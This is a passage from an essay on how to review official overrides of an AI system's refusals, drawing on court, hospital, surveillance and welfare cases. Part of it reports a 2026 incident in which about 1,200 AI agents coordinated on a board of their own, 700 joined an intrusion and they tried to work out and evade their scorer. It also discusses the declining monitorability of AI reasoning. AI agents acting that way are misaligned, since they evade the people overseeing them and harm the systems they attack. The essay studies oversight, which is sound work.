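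The special advocate can talk freely to the excluded person until the government hands over the closed evidence. After that, they can communicate only with permission, according to the court rules set out in vLex's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)*. The special advocate can argue that the government should disclose more, and can challenge the closed evidence in a closed hearing. But if the evidence is that the excluded person met a bomb-maker in Leeds on 4 May, the special advocate cannot ask where that person was that day, and so may never learn that they were in hospital.

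In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), eleven men whom Britain had detained under its 2001 law on foreign terrorism suspects took their case to the European Court of Human Rights. The court accepted that a government may keep some evidence secret, as long as the procedure makes up for the difficulty this causes the detainee. The detainee must know enough about the allegations to give the special advocate effective instructions. A hearing fails this test if the open material contains only general assertions and the decision rests solely or to a decisive degree on closed evidence.

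The court applied the test to each detainee individually. Some had received detailed allegations, such as meetings with named suspects at particular times and places, and they lost on this point. Two others knew that the government accused them of raising money for terrorists, and had seen evidence about the money. But the evidence that supposedly connected the money to terrorism was closed, so they could not answer the central part of the case. These two won, as did two other men who had received little more than general allegations.

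Less than four months later, the House of Lords applied the same test to control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects without a trial. The suspect had to receive enough information to instruct the special advocate effectively, according to The Times' *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009). Lord Hoffmann, who had also sat in the Belmarsh case, reluctantly agreed. He thought the European Court was wrong but that its decision left him no choice.

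The people on the ministry's list might not get even this much, because the ministry has only recorded their names and has not detained them or restricted their movements. In a 2018 case about search and seizure, the UK Supreme Court held that the government did not have to disclose any minimum core of its secret material. People who do not know about the list also cannot instruct a lawyer.

A review could still appoint a special advocate to argue for all 1,900 people as a group. The record alone might give the advocate plenty of evidence, for example if 300 of the requests mention a march and none mentions a power station. Individual cases would be harder, since only the person concerned can explain why their phone was near a substation on Tuesday. Once the danger had passed, the ministry could send people a short summary of why it had named them and invite them to respond. A real plotter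 would also learn something from the summary, so a judge should decide how much it reveals and when to send it.

### When exceptions become routine

Hospitals have far more experience with emergency overrides than courts do. Many let a doctor "break the glass", or open a patient's record without the usual permission. As *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes it, the doctor must give a reason, the system logs the access automatically, and somebody reviews it afterwards. The ministry's adviser lifted the refusal under much the same conditions.

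*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) describes a hospital where this arrangement had failed. From the access logs of its electronic patient records, Rostad and Edsberg found that staff used the exceptions too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. They concluded that auditing the log for misuse was infeasible because the log was huge and many of the recorded reasons were uninformative or came from a predefined list.

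*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* gives rounded figures for what is probably the same Norwegian study. Staff had authorised themselves to open about half of 100,000 patient records, and about 45 per cent of users had done so. The Norwegian guidance *Fact sheet 14 Access control* requires organisations to document the justification for emergency access and follow up each incident as a breach of normal procedure. A hospital that applied that rule to all of these records would have about 50,000 incidents to follow up.

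Most of these staff were probably not snooping. They used the emergency route because their permissions did not fit their ordinary work. Some wrote down useful reasons, and Rostad and Edsberg suggested using those reasons to redesign the permissions so that staff would need fewer exceptions. Similarly, if officials keep lifting the same AI refusal for good reasons, the developer should probably rewrite the rule behind it. Otherwise the reviewers will get used to approving overrides and may approve a bad one.

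Newer research has found similar problems elsewhere in hospitals. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing*, a 2025 review of research on hospital medicine cabinets, reports that many studies found staff overriding the normal checks more often than necessary. The causes included queues and confusion about which overrides the rules allowed. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, a 2020 study of a Korean emergency department, could not determine whether doctors were right to override medication warnings, because the database did not record their reasons.

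Hospital logs are still hard to read by hand. *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow* (2026) counted 112,396 logged actions from 19 emergency doctors over 19 shifts, or almost ten a minute. The count covers all actions, and a reviewer looking for misuse would have to find the overrides among them. Reading all the entries at five seconds each would take about 156 hours.

An AI model could read that log quickly, so its volume is less of an obstacle than it was in 2006. But a model can't recover a reason that nobody wrote down. *Anesthesia Clinical Workload Estimated From Electronic Health Record Documentation* used an American hospital system in which each log entry gives the action, the time, the patient and the user, but not the reason for the action.

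If the ministry's software lets staff choose a reason from a menu, all 412 requests may give the same one, "threat to grid". Staff could instead write a sentence for each request explaining how it relates to the threat. At 20 seconds a sentence, that would take them a little over two hours, spread across three days. Some of the sentences might be lies, but a reviewer can check a specific lie against the intelligence more easily than a menu choice.

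### What AI systems leave behind

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that AI systems are in principle much more auditable than people, because they write out their reasoning and automatically create records that other AI systems can check. But customers can arrange for suppliers not to keep those records, and future systems may not write out their reasoning.

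Forethought notes that contracts often require zero data retention, which means the supplier does not keep the requests or the answers. This requirement is reasonable, because a supplier that stores a government's secret requests is an attractive target for spies. But it also removes the only copy of the record that the ministry does not control.

The ministry can still keep its own log under such a contract, and the supplier will presumably count requests for billing purposes. A less drastic contract could let the supplier delete the text of each request but keep a fingerprint of it. If the ministry later claimed to have found the 14 missing requests, the reviewer could use the fingerprints to check whether they were genuine.

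Classification shuts out most people who might examine the log. *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025) discusses a book in which Deeks, a law professor, describes hard-to-understand AI systems being used in national security work that is already secret. A security clearance gives a reviewer access to the secret material but doesn't make the AI system easier to understand. According to a Lawfare review of the book, even government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind these systems, especially when private contractors train them. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values* adds that AI tools shift power from an agency's lawyers to its engineers. The ministry's reviewer should therefore be able to question the engineers without a ministry lawyer interpreting for them.

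Many AI models write out their reasoning as they work. Suppose an official asked the ministry's system for people who might threaten the grid, and it named the organisers of a rent protest. The written reasoning might show whether the system had found some connection between them and the grid or had treated every organiser as a threat.

In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute warned that this kind of evidence might not last. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), which drew on interviews with 25 experts, called written reasoning the most informative signal for monitoring current models but said it was under significant pressure. The institute's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, added that some of the loss could go unnoticed because nobody routinely tracks many of the properties that oversight depends on. The institute has since tracked them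 in its own tests, and in December Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected. A reviewer should therefore treat visible reasoning as helpful where it exists but not depend on it.

An incident in July 2026 shows how useful readable text can be. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, stopped an intrusion without knowing where it came from, and four days later OpenAI traced it to its own AI agents. According to Perez, the first account described a single system that had strayed during a test. Investigators later reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board they had set up, and that 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the software that scored them worked. That motive would have been much harder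 to infer from network traffic alone. O'Keefe and Winter (2026), who also discuss the incident in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that AI capabilities must not advance at the expense of scrutability.

The agents in that test were also trying to evade their scorer, which is a good reason to run logging software where the AI system cannot reach it.

Losing visible reasoning would probably hurt an override review less than an investigation into a misbehaving model. The main suspect in an override review is usually an official, whose plain-language requests, such as "list the organisers of Saturday's march", can be understood without seeing the model's reasoning. The loss matters more if the official gives an AI agent a broad task, such as protecting the grid, and the agent decides to look for organisers. The official can then blame the agent, and the reviewer has only the agent's actions as evidence.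 *Loss of Oversight* says that monitoring actions provides a baseline of oversight when harmful actions are obviously incriminating, but compiling a list of names may look ordinary.

### Treating AI logs as federal records

Forethought wants US law to require comprehensive logging of the government's use of AI and to designate the logs as federal records. American agencies may destroy federal records only under rules that the National Archives has approved. An official who wiped the log of an override could then be breaking the law, not just an internal policy. The agency would also be responsible for keeping the log, even if it had a zero-retention contract with the supplier.

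Such a law might also influence officials before they act. NIST (1997), the US government's standards institute, observed that people are less likely to try to bypass a security policy if they know an audit log will record what they do.

A full log of the ministry's override would contain the 1,900 names, so preserving it for the reviewer would also preserve the list for anyone who wanted to misuse it, including a later government. A court could hold the only complete copy in encrypted form, and the ministry could then delete its own without destroying the evidence.

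Federal record status would not give outsiders a right to read classified logs. Forethought therefore proposes that software automatically flag suspicious AI behaviour to an oversight body, such as a congressional committee or a court like the one that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance. It also proposes giving GAO more capacity to audit national security AI and making it easier for whistleblowers in national security agencies to talk to Congress. Whistleblowers may be the best hope of explaining the 14 missing requests, because rules about preserving logs can't recover entries that were never made, while the engineer who set up the second connection knows what it was for.

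## The power to undo and to punish

Suppose the engineer explains the 14 missing requests, and the panel concludes that the adviser had no good reason to lift the refusal. Whether the ministry keeps the 1,900 names, and whether the adviser stays in the job, depends on what the panel can do with its finding.

### What a reviewer can order

At a minimum, a reviewer can declare the override unlawful. The declaration may help people who later sue the ministry, but it does not order anyone to do anything. The Belmarsh declaration, for instance, left the detention law in force. A reviewer who can also publish the finding gives journalists and opposition politicians something to use against the ministry, but the names stay where they are unless the ministry gives in.

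Three stronger powers are remedies for the override's effects. The reviewer might order the ministry to stop, destroy the results, or compensate the people it harmed. An order to switch the refusal back on would be pointless here, because the override ended after 72 hours. The reviewer would need to stop the ministry from using the list, which it could otherwise keep doing for years.

Sanctions fall on the person or body that used the override. The adviser might receive a formal warning, or lose their security clearance or job. If the adviser made up the intelligence about the grid, that may be a crime. The reviewer can then refer the case to a prosecutor, who decides whether to bring charges.

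If the only consequence is a remedy such as deleting the list, the next adviser has little to lose. A sanction alone can still leave the government better off, because it keeps the 1,900 names and only has to hire a new adviser. Taxpayers normally pay compensation, so it may barely affect the adviser, even though it seems to combine a remedy with a sanction.

Remedies and sanctions also call for different findings. Suppose the adviser honestly relied on a convincing but forged report about the grid. Punishing the adviser would be unfair, but the protest organisers have just as strong a claim to get their names off the list. The reviewer should therefore be able to order a remedy whenever the override was unjustified, and keep sanctions for officials who lied or made no serious attempt to check.

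### When the effects cannot be reversed

By the thirtieth day, the police may have copied the names into their own database and visited 200 of the organisers at home. If the record shows where the list went, the reviewer can order every recipient to delete it. But the reviewer cannot make police officers forget the names, and if the organisers called off a pre-election march, they cannot hold it once the election is over.

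The reviewer can still ban the use of what people remember from the list. Courts could refuse evidence that came from it. If the tax office audited 40 of the organisers the following year, the government would have to show that it had picked them for some other reason. This ban is harder to enforce than an order to delete a file, because officials can invent another reason, but it makes the list less useful. The reviewer can also tell people that they were on the list. Someone who lost a government contract that spring might then understand why, and have grounds to sue.

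Money is the usual remedy when a harm can't be undone, but it can come too late. *Australian Social Services Scandals* (2026), by the welfare law expert Carney, discusses people whose benefits the government suspended and later repaid in full. Australia's ombudsman had warned that even a short suspension could be "catastrophic" for someone who needed the money for food and rent.

### When a penalty deters

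If a remedy cannot repair the damage, it matters more that the threat of a sanction stops officials from causing it. An adviser who thinks only about costs and benefits will be deterred from an unjustified override if

chance of review × chance that the review finds the override unjustified × chance that the finding leads to a sanction × size of the penalty > gain from the override.

Suppose the adviser values the gain from the list at 10 and the penalty, perhaps dismissal and disgrace, at 100. Suppose also that 90 per cent of overrides are reviewed, that reviewers detect half of the unjustified ones they examine, and that only a tenth of those findings lead to a sanction. The expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 4.5, which is less than the gain of 10, so the adviser goes ahead.

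If three findings in ten led to a sanction, the expected penalty would be 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 100 = 13.5, and the adviser would not override the refusal. Improving the review itself would achieve less. Even if every override were reviewed and every review were correct, a one-in-ten chance of a sanction would raise the expected penalty only to 10, which equals the gain. A government could therefore spend heavily on independent reviewers and perfect logs and still deter nobody if it rarely acted on the findings.

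Another option is to raise the penalty, which would have to be more than 222 instead of 100 if the chance of a sanction were one in ten. However, a harsher penalty can make a sanction less likely, because reviewers may be reluctant to ruin somebody's life over a doubtful case. Expecting parliament to pass an act of indemnity, as Oren Gross's model allows, also lowers that chance.

Remedies reduce the expected gain. If the adviser expects a reviewer to have the list destroyed before anyone can do much with it, the gain might fall from 10 to 4, and the original expected penalty of 4.5 would be enough to deter the adviser. A quick remedy can therefore deter people even where sanctions are rare.

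The calculation assumes that the person who gains is also the one who is punished. If the minister wanted the list and told the adviser to find an excuse, the minister benefits while the adviser takes the blame. A sanction has to apply to whoever gave the order, which is another reason to record who that was.

A common objection is that the fear of punishment will also stop officials from using overrides they should use. An adviser facing a real attack might waste an hour consulting lawyers. Suppose, keeping the same invented numbers, that reviews wrongly condemn 5 per cent of justified overrides. The expected penalty for a justified override is then 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.3 × 100 = 1.35, which is a tenth of the expected penalty for an unjustified one and very small compared with the damage from a blackout.

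The adviser may not see it that way, because the whole country benefits from stopping a blackout but only the adviser risks the penalty. If the attack never happens, the adviser may get no credit. But an adviser who hesitates and fails to prevent a blackout can also expect an inquiry, which gives advisers a reason to act.

The answer also depends heavily on the assumption that reviewers wrongly condemn only 5 per cent of justified overrides. They might do much worse at judging whether an attack was coming. If they wrongly condemned 30 per cent, the expected penalty for a justified override would be 8.1, and a sensible official might well hold back. Reserving sanctions for lies and recklessness would reduce such mistakes, but it would also let some bad overrides go unpunished, since proving a lie is harder than proving an error. If the share of unjustified overrides that reviewers catch fell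 from 0.5 to 0.4, the expected penalty for those overrides would be 10.8, still just enough to deter them.

US surveillance law offers some evidence of how officials respond to stricter rules and penalties. The FBI can search for Americans' names in communications that US intelligence agencies collect by targeting foreigners abroad. In 2024 Congress tightened the rules for these searches and added criminal and civil penalties for breaking the surveillance law. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, counts 7,413 such search terms in 2025, more than the 5,518 in 2024 but fewer than in earlier years. ODNI attributes the drop from those earlier years largely to technical and policy controls and to "individual caution" about following the new rules. The totals don't show whether the searches officials stopped making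 were abusive or useful. They suggest that officials change their behaviour when the rules get stricter, which both supporters and critics of sanctions would expect.

### Surveillance first, approval later

The United States and Britain both let officials start some secret surveillance in an emergency and seek a judge's approval afterwards. Both systems rely mainly on remedies.

In the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 normally requires the government to get an order from a special court before it wiretaps a suspected spy or terrorist. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise the wiretap at once if the facts would justify an order, but must tell one of the court's judges at the time and apply for an order within seven days. Congress raised this limit from the original 24 hours to 72 hours in 2001 and to seven days in 2008.

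The wiretap must end when the government has the information it wanted, the judge refuses the application or seven days pass, whichever comes first. If the government never gets an order, it may not use the information in any trial or official hearing. It also may not use what it learned about American citizens and permanent residents for any other purpose without their consent. The attorney general can make an exception if the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury. The judge must normally notify any American named in the application, but the government can ask to delay or waive the notice.

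Foreigners get less protection because the wider ban on use does not cover information about them. For everyone, the rule mainly bans using the information rather than requiring its destruction. An agent who has heard that two suspects will meet on Thursday still knows it after the judge refuses approval.

Britain's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* has a shorter deadline and allows a stronger remedy. A judicial commissioner must normally approve a warrant before it takes effect. In urgent cases, the official can issue it first and then inform a commissioner, who must decide by the end of the third working day after the day of issue. If the commissioner refuses, the warrant lapses and the surveillance must stop as soon as reasonably practicable. The commissioner can order the destruction of the material or set conditions on keeping and using it. But what officials did under the warrant before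 the refusal remains lawful.

Officials therefore have no reason to fear punishment for an honest mistake about urgency, but they can lose everything they collected. An official who expects to lose the material has little to gain from a bad warrant. This seems a good model for AI overrides, provided that refusal is a real possibility.

Refusals are very rare in Britain. The *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), the latest from IPCO, which oversees these powers, gives the following figures for two kinds of targeted warrant. Equipment interference means hacking a phone or computer.

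| Warrants in 2024 | Approved | Of which urgent | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interception | 3,058 | 264 (9%) | 1 |
| Equipment interference | 3,028 | 565 (19%) | 8 |

The refusals cover ordinary and urgent warrants together. Even if all nine had concerned urgent warrants, commissioners would have refused only about 1 per cent of those.

Reviewers who refuse few applications may still challenge others. Across all the powers they oversee, the commissioners asked for more information in 93 cases, and in most of these the official supplied it or rewrote the application. IPCO also handles a much larger number of requests for communications data, such as who called whom. In 2024 its staff rejected 65 of those but sent 29,129 back for more work, about 9 per cent of their decisions, most often because the request had not shown that the data was necessary. Such corrections are easier to make before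 surveillance starts, but under an urgent warrant it may already be under way while the official revises the application.

The American figures are less informative about emergencies. The act requires the government to tell committees of Congress how often it used the emergency power and how often the court then approved or refused. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts publishes yearly totals of the applications the court granted, modified and denied, but does not have to count emergencies separately. The Washington Times (2018) reported that in 2017 the court denied 26 applications in full and 50 in part, after rejecting only 21 in roughly 40 years.

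Part of that jump may come from a different way of counting. The Department of Justice counts the final applications it files, while the courts' office counts proposed ones. If the government drops a proposal because a judge objects, the objection may never appear in the department's figures.

Either the British or the American deadline would have improved on the 30-day review in the ministry's case. If the adviser had lifted the refusal on a Monday evening, the British deadline would have fallen on Thursday, about when the override ended, and the American one on the following Monday. The 30-day review gives the ministry nearly four weeks after the override ends to use the names. A reviewer probably cannot read 412 requests and test the intelligence in three days, but a judge could freeze the list in that time and leave the full review for later.

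### The rulings that did not stop Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments. Nobody justified it as an emergency measure, but it is relevant here because it continued even though a tribunal repeatedly ruled against the government.

Centrelink, the welfare agency, compared what people had told it about their earnings with their tax records. Benefits depended on what someone earned in each fortnight, but the computer averaged earnings over a longer period. A person might earn A$13,000 in six months of work, then claim benefits for six months without a job. That averages A$500 a fortnight over the year, so the computer would count A$500 of undeclared income in every fortnight of unemployment. The government's own data showed that fewer than one client in ten had a steady income.

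Centrelink had previously checked these mismatches against actual fortnightly earnings, and only 7 per cent had led to a debt. Under Robodebt, people had to prove they owed nothing, sometimes with pay slips that were years old. In *Robo-Debt Illegality*, Carney (2018) argued that this was plainly unlawful because the agency had to prove a debt before collecting it. Carney had heard welfare appeals as a part-time tribunal member for nearly forty years and had ruled against Robodebt himself.

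People who persisted with their appeals generally won. They might need to go through two reviews inside the agency before they reached the tribunal, which heard their cases in private and did not publish its decisions. Centrelink could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, whose decisions were public, but it accepted each loss and kept sending out debt notices. Carney calls this "administrative non-acquiescence", an American term for obeying a ruling in one case while leaving the policy unchanged. Many other people paid because they assumed the agency must be right. The ombudsman also investigated, but did not press the question of whether the scheme was legal.

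Georgia van Toorn and Carney call spaces of this kind "algorithmic grey holes". In the grey holes that Dyzenhaus describes, the prisoner has little chance of winning, but people did win at the tribunal. The review was substantive for the person who appealed but close to nominal for the scheme as a whole, because when Centrelink lost, it only had to give up that one debt. An agency that sends out 100 false debts and loses the two that people challenge still collects the other 98.

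The courts had more effect. In a test case in November 2019, the Federal Court found that the agency had no proper evidence for the debt, and a class action for hundreds of thousands of people followed. By then the scheme had raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, as Carney (2026) recounts in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The government had to repay or write off A$1.75 billion, and a further settlement in 2025 brought the total to A$2.4 billion. Refunds could not undo all the harm, which included some suicides.

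Carney thinks that later reforms have repaired the routes for individual complaints but done too little about failures that affect everyone in a system. Another automated welfare system, which suspends the payments of jobseekers who miss their obligations, supports that view. In August 2025 the ombudsman found that the government was running it contrary to law. Parliament had replaced an automatic penalty with a decision based on the person's circumstances, but nobody had reprogrammed the system. Carney also cites an estimate that the system put about 310,000 people at risk of losing their benefits because it counted a 28-day deadline from the wrong date.

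If one organiser found out, complained and won, the ministry could likewise delete that name and keep the other 1,899. A reviewer who finds the override unjustified should be able to order a remedy for everyone on the list, whether or not they complained. Publishing the rulings, as Carney recommends, would help. A stricter rule would require an agency that loses a case either to appeal or to apply the ruling to everyone in the same position.

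### Canada's two verdicts on one emergency

In early 2022 protesters, many of them opposed to Covid restrictions, filled the centre of Ottawa with trucks for about three weeks, and others blocked border crossings to the United States. On 14 February the government invoked the Emergencies Act for the first time since Parliament passed it in 1988. During the nine-day emergency, it banned some public gatherings and told banks to freeze the assets of people involved.

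The act requires an inquiry after every use. In early 2023 the Public Order Emergency Commission, led by Judge Paul Rouleau, concluded that the government had met the very high legal standard for using the act, though Rouleau did not think the facts were overwhelming. The courts have so far disagreed. Federal Court judge Richard Mosley ruled in January 2024 that there had been no national emergency to justify using it, and three appeal judges unanimously upheld his ruling in January 2026.

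The Federal Court of Appeal's *2026 FCA 6* (2026) explains that Parliament defined the act's terms narrowly to prevent abuses like those under the earlier War Measures Act. The court found that the government had not shown reasonable grounds to believe that there was a threat to national security, as the act defines it, or that existing laws could not deal with the blockades. It also found two breaches of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The ban on gatherings criminalized even peaceful protesters, and banks had to disclose people's property without a warrant.

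The result would surprise Vermeule, because common law courts have usually deferred to governments that declare an emergency (Administrative Law Matters, *Not Such an Emergency*, 2026). It is not final, because on 22 October 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the government's appeal and cross-appeals by two civil liberties groups (Bronskill, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal*, 2026).

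The commission and the courts reached opposite conclusions about the same decision, although the commission was independent and could question ministers in public. If the commission had been the only reviewer, the only finding would have been that the government was right. A second reviewer is therefore valuable even when the first is honest, particularly on a question as open to judgement as whether an emergency existed.

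Neither review could undo much. The police had cleared the trucks and the emergency was over long before the commission reported, and Mosley's ruling came 23 months after the event. The courts could still declare the government's decision unlawful, and the government has spent more than two years fighting that declaration. In its request to the Supreme Court, it complained that the lower courts' reasoning "neuters" the act, according to The Canadian Press' *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). This suggests that the government expects the ruling to restrain it next time.

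The government also accuses the judges of "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight". This is the over-deterrence objection again, and Mosley partly anticipated it. Canadian Lawyer's *FCA upholds 2024 ruling that Liberal government unreasonably invoked Emergencies Act* quotes him expressing considerable sympathy for the ministers and saying that, had he been at their tables, he "may have agreed" that the act was necessary. He still ruled against them, which was probably easier because his ruling did not end anybody's career. A judge who also had to dismiss a minister might have looked harder for a reason to find the decision lawful.

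A sanction based on hindsight would be unfair, because the adviser in the ministry could act only on the intelligence available that night. But hindsight is fair when choosing a remedy. If it turns out a month later that nobody was planning to attack the grid, the ministry has no reason to keep the names, however sensible the override looked at the time.

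## How to tell a nominal review from a real one

An honest review can find in the government's favour, as Canada's commission did, so the board that has cleared all of its ministry's overrides may be conscientious, or it may be willing to clear anything.

A review is real if its result would have been different had the override been unjustified. If the adviser had made up the attack on the grid, a real review would have caught it and led to consequences for the adviser or the list. Nobody can directly observe what the board would have done in that case, because each override has one set of facts and gets one review. Outsiders have to infer it from the board's record or test the board with cases whose answers they already know.

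A harsh board can fail this test as well as a lenient one. A board that decided by coin toss would condemn about half of all overrides, and the press might praise it for that, but its findings would not depend on whether the overrides were justified.

### Forty reviews without an adverse finding

Suppose the board has reviewed 40 overrides and condemned none. Suppose also that a real board condemns 60 per cent of unjustified overrides and mistakenly condemns 2 per cent of justified ones, while a nominal board condemns 1 per cent of either kind, perhaps over a missing signature.

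If 10 per cent of overrides are unjustified, the real board condemns 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.078 of all the overrides it sees. The chance that it condemns none out of 40 is 0.922⁴⁰, or about 0.039. For the rubber stamp the chance is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67, so the rubber stamp fits the record about 17 times better. The comparison changes a great deal with the share of overrides that are unjustified:

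| Share of overrides that are unjustified | Share the real board condemns | Chance it condemns none of 40 | Same chance for the rubber stamp | How much better the rubber stamp fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 19.4% | 0.02% | 67% | about 3,700 times |
| 10% | 7.8% | 3.9% | 67% | about 17 times |
| 1% | 2.6% | 35% | 67% | about twice |

Suppose a person initially believes that nine in ten boards are real, and so puts the chance that this one is a rubber stamp at one in ten. The 40 clean reviews should raise that estimate to about two in three if 10 per cent of overrides are unjustified, but only to about one in six if 1 per cent are.

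A board that condemns few overrides may be reviewing them only nominally, or almost all the overrides may be justified. The ministry will say they are, and its critics will say many are not. The board's record can't settle that argument because it fits both explanations. A strict board also deters officials from making bad overrides, so the best boards may have the least to condemn. The few refusals by Britain's judicial commissioners are ambiguous for the same reason.

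Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, discuss the same ambiguity in human review of AI systems' work. If a reviewer approves most outputs unchanged, the system may be very good or the review may be ceremonial. Kasneci and Kasneci call it "fictional human oversight" when a person officially supervises an AI system but lacks the practical capacity to judge it independently, because they lack time, expertise, evidence, authority or an incentive to object. Their paper is a perspective piece with no new data on how common this is, but it suggests measures such as how long reviewers spend on each case and how many deliberately planted errors they catch.

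### Ten seeded cases

Fictitious cases can test a review board even when people disagree about how many real overrides are unjustified, because whoever writes the cases knows the right answer. Suppose a court's staff write ten fictitious overrides, all unjustified, and mix them in with the board's real files over a year. In one, the intelligence report is dated two days after the adviser lifted the refusal. In another, the adviser cites a threat to a dam, but the requests are all about a teachers' union.

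Suppose the board clears all ten. A real board misses each one with a probability of 0.4, so the chance that it misses them all is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001. The rubber stamp's chance is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. The result is therefore more than 8,000 times as likely from a rubber stamp as from a real board, whatever share of the ministry's real overrides was unjustified. Even three misses out of three would be nearly as strong evidence of a rubber stamp as the 40 ordinary reviews were when 10 per cent of overrides were unjustified. A single catch would favour the real board by 60 to one.

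These figures assume that the seeded cases are about as hard as real ones. If the staff hid the flaws so well that a real board would catch only 20 per cent of them, it would have a 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, chance of missing all ten, and a rubber-stamp board would be only about eight times as likely to miss them all. The flaws also have to vary. If all ten files had the same wrong date, a board that never looks at dates would miss them all, and we would learn little more from the ten cases than from one.

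The staff should include some justified overrides too, or a board could score perfectly by condemning every override. They could also send two panels files that differ only in the intelligence report, which names a substation and a day in one version and describes a quarrel among protest organisers in the other. If both panels approve in the same words, the intelligence probably made no difference to them.

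The board should know that some of its cases will be seeded, but not which ones. Knowing this will probably make it more careful, as the surprise back-checks may have done for Gujarat's pollution auditors. Somebody also has to tell the board that a case is invented before it acts on it, for example by ordering the police to delete a list that doesn't exist.

Seeded cases test whether the board notices a bad override, but not whether the ministry acts on the board's findings. Because the invented file is complete, they also don't show how the board would cope with a ministry that left 14 requests out of its log.

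### Israel's detention cases

No published study seems to have tested a court with seeded cases, so researchers have studied ordinary decisions instead. In *Lifting the Veil of Secrecy*, Krebs (2012) examined how the Israeli Supreme Court reviewed administrative detention, the practice of holding people without charge to prevent them from doing something dangerous. Legal scholars had praised the court's review as robust, mostly because of a few famous judgments. In those judgments, the judges promised to probe the secret evidence on the detainee's behalf, since they see it without the detainee or the defence lawyer present.

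Krebs, who had worked as a legal adviser in the chambers of the court's president, read all 322 cases from 2000 to 2010. None ended in an order to release the detainee, and the court never openly rejected the secret evidence. She left out one well-known case, in which the court ruled that the state could not hold Lebanese prisoners as bargaining chips. She excluded it because the court decided it on a question of law, not on whether anyone was dangerous.

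Most of the cases (282) concerned military detention orders against Palestinians. Detainees withdrew 102 of these petitions before the hearing and another 53 after the judges had seen the secret evidence. Of the 127 petitions that reached a judgment, 89 received judgments of one to six lines.

The number of petitions kept rising while the number of detainees fell, which was odd because nobody was winning. Krebs interviewed 17 people, including judges, lawyers on both sides, security officials and former detainees, and learned that many lawyers filed petitions to bargain. A petition made the Israeli Security Agency look at the case again. If the agency still wanted to hold the person, a state lawyer assessed the evidence and sometimes pressed for a deal. The state might promise to let the detention end in a few months, and the detainee would withdraw the petition. The judges bargained too,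 and brokered an agreement in 9 per cent of the military cases whose decisions she analysed.

So the court had some influence that its rulings do not show, though it is hard to say how much. The detainee's lawyer had to negotiate without knowing what the evidence was, and agency officials told Krebs that in many cases they had intended the same outcome anyway. In those cases the petition changed nothing. One defence lawyer objected that if the agency was willing to let somebody go in a few months, its case was weak and it should have released the person at once.

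The deals also make the rulings harder to interpret. If the state settles its weakest cases, the judges see mostly strong ones, and even strict judges would release few people. But the settlements probably can't explain the whole record. The court ruled in 167 cases across all types of detention. Even if only 1 per cent of those detentions were unjustified, 167 rulings without a release would favour the rubber stamp by about 15 to one, using the invented rates above.

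The interviews are better evidence than this arithmetic, because the judges described the problem themselves. One said judges could not disagree with the agency's story because no defence lawyer was there to say that something never happened. Four of the five judges interviewed wanted special advocates. One state lawyer expected that they would probably not change the outcomes and would only make the process "look better", and a defence lawyer opposed them for that reason.

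Yet the same court reviewed some cases more strictly than others. Of the thirteen appeals under a separate law that covers detention inside Israel, four succeeded in part, and in two the court shortened the detention. State lawyers told Krebs that the judges looked harder at detentions of Israelis. They and the security officials also said that scrutiny suffers when there are many cases, and one official compared the military cases to an "assembly line". A board might review three AI overrides a year properly but approve them with little scrutiny if the number reached 300.

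The court had the most effect on general rules. For example, it told the army to question detainees soon after arrest and struck down orders that let officers hold people for up to 18 days without involving a judge. It did not release the people who had brought that case.

In a more recent pattern, cases end before judges hear them. Or Bassok's *Habeas Corpus and the Strategy of “Catch Us If You Can”* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) describes a lawyer who filed more than 60 petitions for people the army had detained in Gaza during the war. The army released every one of them before the hearing, and the court then closed the petitions because there was nothing left to decide. If the petitions caused the releases, they worked well for those detainees. But the court never ruled on whether the army could detain them, and most of the thousands of other detainees had no petition. A count of adverse findings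 would be zero, as in Krebs's study, but for a different reason.

### The Guantanamo tribunals

After the Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that prisoners at Guantanamo could challenge their detention, the Pentagon set up Combatant Status Review Tribunals. According to JURIST's *Guantanamo combatant status reviews ‘show trials’* (2006), the military held 558 of these hearings and found that 38 prisoners were not enemy combatants. Judged only by that rate of 6.8 per cent, the tribunals look respectable, because the real board above would condemn a similar share, 7.8 per cent, if a tenth of overrides were unjustified.

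*No-Hearing Hearings* (Denbeaux and Denbeaux, 2011) examines how the tribunals reached their decisions. Its two lead authors represented two of the prisoners, but they relied on the Pentagon's own documents. *Guantanamo* (Denbeaux, Denbeaux and colleagues), which they wrote with their students, lists the findings. The government called no witnesses at any hearing. The tribunals always presumed the government's classified evidence was reliable, and refused every prisoner who asked to see it. They also refused every request for a witness from outside the camp. In 81 per cent of cases they decided on the day of the hearing.

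Each prisoner had a "personal representative" instead of a lawyer. In most cases the two met once, for no more than 90 minutes. Before one of the earliest hearings, the meeting lasted ten minutes, including translation. Some representatives argued for the government.

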